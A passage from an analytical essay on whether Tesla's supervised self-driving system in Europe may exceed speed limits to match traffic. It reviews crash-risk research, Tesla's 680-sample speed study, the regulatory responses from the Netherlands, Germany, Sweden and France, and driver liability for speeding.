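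| Original | 29.8 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Original with rules on its actions | 98.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 38.8 |
| Retrained with signs as input | 96.2 | 57.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 |

For speed, the external rules worked slightly better than retraining. They did much worse on routing, such as avoiding a one-way street, because the car needs a different plan, not just a slower one. Tesla's objection is therefore stronger for manoeuvres than for speed. The experiment used a simulator with perfect information about the signs, and PlanT-2 is not Tesla's network, but it shows that a planner trained by imitation can follow a limit imposed from outside.

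A speed cap might cause problems if the network's plan depends on going faster, for example to pull into a gap that closes before the slower car arrives. The network should therefore also receive the maximum speed as an input, so that it can plan within the limit. In Smirnova and colleagues' tests, however, collisions fell overall with the external rules, from 43.3% of scenarios to 28.5%, which is still a very high rate.

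Tesla's dossier also suggests that its system already has such a maximum. It describes a component called "vision max speed" that can raise the car's "current maximum speed" above the limit the system has determined. One of the exemptions Tesla requests would let the system adjust that maximum to suit the surrounding traffic. The dossier doesn't establish whether the maximum is a hard cap or only an input that the network usually stays within. If it is only an input, Tesla would have to add a hard cap, but it could already choose not to raise the maximum above the determined limit.

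Tesla's other two reasons are that the Regulation prevents "intuitive and safe actions" and limits usability and comfort. These reasons concern whether the restrictions are desirable, and regulators can weigh them without accepting that compliance is impossible.

Even a perfect cap at the speed limit the car displayed would not have prevented most of its speeding in Brussels. The car displayed too high a limit so often that it must have done so on at least 13 of the 16 segments where it sped.

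## Whether an automated car may exceed the limit to match traffic

An automated car can exceed the speed limit by mistake or by design. If it reads the limit in a 30 km/h zone as 50 and drives at 50, it is speeding by mistake, and better perception would help. Speeding is deliberate when the car reads the limit correctly but drives at 33 because somebody has allowed it an extra 10%, and preventing that requires changing the setting. Although a regulator cannot ban errors, it can ban deliberate speeding outright.

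One car can do both at once. If *d* is the detected limit, *L* the limit in force and *k* the speed margin, the car may drive at *d*(1 + *k*), so it can exceed the limit in force by up to

(*d* − *L*) + *kd*.

The term in brackets is the error in the detected limit, and *kd* is the deliberate excess. If the car detects a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and the margin is 10%, the error adds 20 km/h to its speed and the deliberate excess adds another 5 km/h.

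### Two ways to raise the set speed

Tesla's supervised system has had two functions in Europe that let it drive faster than the detected limit. Speed Offset is a margin that the driver chooses, and Contextual Max Speed adjusts to the flow of traffic (GoAuto, *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology*, 2026).

Tesla's fifth requested exemption from the European rules would permit the automatic function "in certain cases". The function uses a component called "vision max speed", which seems to be the internal name for Contextual Max Speed. Tesla presumably needs the exemption because UN Regulation 171 bases the set speed on either the detected limit or the driver's choice, and the software would override the detected limit without the driver's input.

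Tesla has justified the function in two ways. In 2024 it told American customers that an earlier version let the car drive at the speed the car "determines is most natural" (Klender, *Tesla adds new feature with FSD Beta v12*). In its European dossier, Tesla says that vision max speed corrects wrongly detected limits. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), likewise describes a speed that adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

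Correcting a wrong limit is a legitimate aim, but the speed of traffic is weak evidence of the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car detects a limit of 30 on 100 streets, and that the limit is really 30 on 90 of them and 50 on the other ten. Traffic moves at 45 or more on eight of the streets with a limit of 50 and, because people speed, on 27 of those with a limit of 30. If the car speeds up whenever traffic is this fast, it will correct eight errors but break the limit on 27 streets where it had detected the limit correctly.

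The other justification for exceeding a limit is that keeping to it would sometimes be more dangerous, even when the car has detected it correctly.

### The traffic-matching argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Traffic often drives faster than the limit.
2. A car whose speed differs from that of the traffic around it is more likely to crash.
3. So where traffic exceeds the limit, a car that matches it is safer than one that keeps to the limit.
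4. An automated car should drive at the safer speed.

The first premise is true of many roads. Traficom calls speeding "very common in Finland". In the British government's measurements of free-flowing traffic in recent years, more than 40% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and on motorways, but only about 10% did on single carriageways with the national limit. On a road where 40% of drivers speed, the median driver still complies, so a car that matched the median would have no reason to exceed the limit. The argument applies only to roads where most drivers speed, which exist but are fewer.

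The second premise comes largely from a study that David Solomon published for the US Bureau of Public Roads in 1964. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on main rural roads with ordinary traffic speeds there. Drivers near the average speed had the lowest crash rate, and the rate rose steeply on both sides in a U-shaped curve.

The evidence for the slow side of the curve is weak. Solomon took the speeds of the crashed cars from accident reports, which relied on estimates by drivers and police. Errors in those estimates can produce a U shape by themselves. Suppose 90% of cars drive near the average speed, 10% drive slowly, and both groups are equally likely to crash. Of 100 crashed cars, 90 are then average and ten are slow. If the reports misclassify a tenth of each group, they list 18 slow cars and 82 average ones, and slow driving appears about twice as dangerous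 as average driving.

The cars Solomon counted as slow also included some that had slowed to turn. When a later American study separated out the turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide avoided some of these problems in 1997. They reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars from physical evidence and compared each with the speeds of cars that passed the same place at the same time of day on the same day of the week. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of being in a crash that caused injury doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. In a second study, on rural roads, they found that cars travelling slower than average had a lower risk.

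Other studies compared whole roads or regions and found more deaths where speeds varied more. Gary Davis showed in 2002 that this pattern can arise even if slow drivers are the safest. Suppose a driver's risk doubles with every 5 km/h of speed. On one road, everybody drives at 60 km/h, with a risk of 1. On another, half drive at 50, with a risk of ¼, and half at 70, with a risk of 4. The second road has the same average speed but more than twice the average risk. However, a driver there who sped up from 50 to 70 to match the faster drivers would multiply their own risk by 16.

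The idea that matching traffic is safer has some basis. Ezra Hauer calculated in 1971 that a car at the median speed passes, and is passed by, the fewest other vehicles, and a collision can happen each time one vehicle overtakes another. A car doing 50 km/h on a motorway where others do 120 is plainly a hazard. But a car that keeps to a correctly detected limit is seldom that much slower than traffic. More often it is doing 50 among cars doing 56, and it may get tailgated.

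The conclusion in the third step also leaves out the effect of the extra speed on crash risk. The World Health Organization estimates that each 1% increase in mean speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 4%, so if all traffic drove 10% faster, that risk would rise by almost half. These estimates are based on human drivers. An automated car may react sooner, but it still needs more distance to brake from a higher speed.

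The argument is also about collisions between vehicles. A child who runs into a 30 km/h street is endangered by the car's speed relative to the child, and is no safer because the car is keeping pace with the one in front. So the case for matching traffic is strongest on motorways, particularly during the few seconds in which a car merges, and weakest on residential streets. In Finland, however, the system could not exceed the 120 km/h maximum on motorways, while elsewhere the driver could set a margin of up to 50%, according to Traficom.

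A further problem is that if many automated cars match the traffic, they help keep it above the limit. Suppose four cars on a street drive at 40 to 46 km/h and a fifth keeps to the limit of 30. If two of the four become automated and match the traffic, the median speed stays above 40. If they keep to the limit instead, three of the five cars drive at 30, and the median falls to 30. On a narrow street, the cars behind them also have to slow down. Traficom expects the technology to be open to every manufacturer about two years after an EU approval, so regulators can reasonably consider the effect of a whole fleet now.

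### Tesla's 680 samples

Tesla's evidence for the exemption is a study comparing its cars' speeds with those of the vehicles around them. Tesla drew 708 random samples from its European engineering fleet. In every sample, vision max speed had raised the set speed above the detected limit, the car was driving faster than that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way ahead or behind. Tesla then removed the samples in which the car's speed or the median speed of nearby traffic was below 25 km/h, which left 680.

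The car was slightly faster than the median of the nearby traffic in 12 of the 680 samples, and at or below it in the other 668 (98%). If the samples are independent, the true share of faster cases is probably between 1% and 3%. So when this function makes a Tesla exceed the detected limit near other vehicles, the car rarely drives faster than most of them, which is somewhat in Tesla's favour.

Each sample required another vehicle nearby, so the study can't show how the car behaves on an empty road, such as a residential street at night. The comparison isn't always informative in traffic either. If the only other vehicle is behind the Tesla and can't overtake, it has to match the Tesla's speed, even if the Tesla is speeding.

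The larger gap is that Tesla compared the cars' speeds with traffic, not with the legal limit. A car doing 44 in a 30 zone behind another doing 45 counts as a success. Tesla still concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". To test that, Tesla would have to look up the legal limit for each sample and count how often the detected limit was too low and how often the car exceeded a correctly detected limit.

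Tesla's summary also differs slightly from its detailed results. According to the summary, the car stayed at or below the speed of the fastest nearby vehicle in 99.9% of cases, but according to the detailed results, it never exceeded that speed. The discrepancy hardly affects the result and may come from a single low-speed sample that Tesla later removed, since one exception among the 708 samples would round to 99.9%.

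ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the system drives at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98% of the time. The study covers only moments when the car was already over the detected limit and other vehicles were nearby, so it doesn't show how often this is true of driving in general.

### What a margin can and cannot correct

Traficom reports two justifications for letting the driver exceed the detected limit by some margin. The car might otherwise disrupt traffic moving faster than the limit. The system also sometimes detects too low a limit, and the driver then needs a way to avoid driving too slowly.

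A 10% margin rarely makes up for a wrongly detected limit, because limits usually differ by more than that. If the car detects 30 on a 50 street, it needs a margin of 67% to reach the true limit. It needs 40% if it detects 50 on a 70 road, and 29% if it detects 70 on a 90 road. Ten per cent is enough only for small steps between high limits, such as 120 to 130. The old maximum of 50% would have covered many more of these errors, but it would also have allowed 45 in every correctly detected 30 zone. A driver who sees that the limit is wrong can instead press the accelerator or raise the set speed on that street, without affecting the car's speed on other streets.

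When the detected limit is too high, any margin above it makes the error worse. In the table's scenario, a pedestrian steps out 8.5 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone. The car starts braking after half a second, at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h, it stops just in time.

| Detected limit (km/h) | Speed margin | Set speed (km/h) | Speed at the pedestrian (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 10% | 33 | 17 |
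| 30 | 50% | 45 | 39 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 | 47 |
| 50 | 10% | 55 | 53 |
| 50 | 50% | 75 | 75 |

Cutting the margin from 50% to 10% makes a large difference when the car has detected the limit correctly. But if the car detects a 30 km/h limit as 50, even a margin of zero leaves it 20 km/h over. Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026) makes the same point about misread signs, outdated maps and temporary limits at roadworks. In the Belgian test, the drivers allowed no margin, and the car still sped on more than half of the 30 km/h segments.

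A small margin over the limit has one reasonable technical use, which is to offset speedometer error. UN rules forbid a speedometer to show less than the true speed but let it show somewhat more, so a car that holds an indicated 30 may be doing 28. A few per cent extra would make up the difference, but if the size of the error is known, the software could correct the speed measurement instead.

### Sweden, Germany and the Dutch change

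The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's system in April 2026 with a margin of up to 50% over the speed limit, and other EU countries have been arguing about it since. Sweden's Transport Administration, which manages the state roads, wrote to the EU's technical committee on 30 April. It argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed legal limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It wants the function removed and recommends voting against the system if it isn't. GoAuto reports that a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote and was still assessing its position in June.

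In July, France refused to authorise the system, partly because the car could exceed the speed limit by up to 50% when traffic was faster, according to Clubic's *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*. France has since allowed road tests with two cars.

On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry announced that it would support approval of Tesla's system under an agreement with the company that the system may exceed the permitted speed by at most 10%. MotorBox's *Tesla FSD, la Germania ora spinge per il via libera UE* reports that the ministry based this on traffic flow, not safety, saying that slight excesses can make traffic flow more smoothly in some situations. The minister, Steffen Bilger, was sworn in on 8 September and discussed the system with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the next day (taz's *Bundesregierung für Tesla-Fahrassistent* (2026)).

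The 10% margin does not match how Germany enforces speed limits. German speed cameras typically deduct 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. A car actually travelling at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would escape a fine, but one travelling at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would not.

On 3 November RDW approved the change Germany had asked for. The largest margin fell from 50% to 10%, and it now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are off by default, though RDW did not specify which. In Tesla Mag's (2026) translation, RDW's notice describes a percentage above the limit in force, to be used where safety and traffic flow require it. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* more accurately refers to the detected limit, since that is the only limit to which the car can apply the percentage. Tesla has since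 delivered the change in a software update, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*.

Resetting the margin to zero at the start of every trip probably matters more than lowering its maximum. Previously, a driver could set it to 50% once, forget about it and speed for months. Now the driver has to request any margin again on each trip.

RDW approved a second set of changes on 16 November. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that when Contextual Max Speed sets the maximum, the on-screen indicator now pulses, and the driver must confirm a higher maximum by scrolling up with a wheel on the steering wheel. If the car then exceeds the road's limit, the on-screen limit sign flashes red. Above 130 km/h, the driver must keep both hands on the steering wheel.

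Under these rules the software proposes a speed above the limit and a person decides whether to accept it. It is unclear whether the 10% ceiling also applies to a maximum the driver has confirmed. If it doesn't, the German condition limits only one of the two functions. The red flashing depends on the detected limit, so it would not appear if a car detected 50 in a 30 zone and drove at 50.

The EU committee discussed the system in June and October but has not yet voted, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December (Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026)). The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to include the words "with possible vote", according to Mannes in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.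 In November, Finland became the eleventh country to allow the system. Those eleven had a little over 15% of the population, and Clubic estimates that German support would raise the share to about a third.

Grassi explains in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that a rejection would also end the national approvals. Countries that already have the system on their roads but dislike the 10% margin therefore have to decide whether the margin is bad enough to justify losing the system.

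### Who answers for the excess

The driver supervising an automated car is responsible for any speeding. Denmark's road authority takes this view, the German ministry calls the driver 100% responsible, and Clubic quotes Jukka Juhola of Traficom as saying that the driver always gets the speeding fine. Police in Parker, Colorado, took the same position when they stopped a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver said he hadn't been driving, but the police replied that drivers using assistance systems are still legally responsible, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

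Holding the driver responsible for speeding is fair when the driver has chosen the margin, because the driver knows the car may go 10% over and can set the margin back to zero. It was harder to defend when the software could raise the maximum by itself, because the driver was then held responsible for a decision that Tesla's network had made. The new confirmation step largely fixes that problem. It is hardest to defend when the car misreads the limit, because the law still expects the driver to have seen the sign, but a driver who trusts the display doesn't know that the car is speeding.

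Legal responsibility alone also can't determine what a regulator should approve. Denmark and Estonia accepted the system partly because the driver is legally responsible for its speed. That responsibility determines who pays the fine and may make some drivers more careful, but it doesn't make a car travelling at a given speed any less dangerous to pedestrians.

A driverless car has no driver to fine. The California law that introduced emergency geofencing messages also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, a person in the driving seat will not be liable for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. The company responsible for the feature will answer to a regulator instead.

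A manufacturer that let its driverless fleet exceed the speed limit by up to 10% would be making speeding a company policy. Its cars would break the limit thousands of times a day without any driver having consented. The manufacturer could still argue that matching traffic is safer, but, like anyone else who thinks a limit is too low, it would have to persuade a legislature to change the limit or create an exception.

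Investigators would need to determine whether a car exceeded the limit by mistake or by design, because the remedies differ. In the pending US petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones (DP26010), the useful evidence would be the detected limit and the set speed in each car's log. If a car detected the school limit but its set speed was higher, somebody at Tesla chose to allow that. If it detected the ordinary limit, the fault lies in the map, the camera or the software that combines them.
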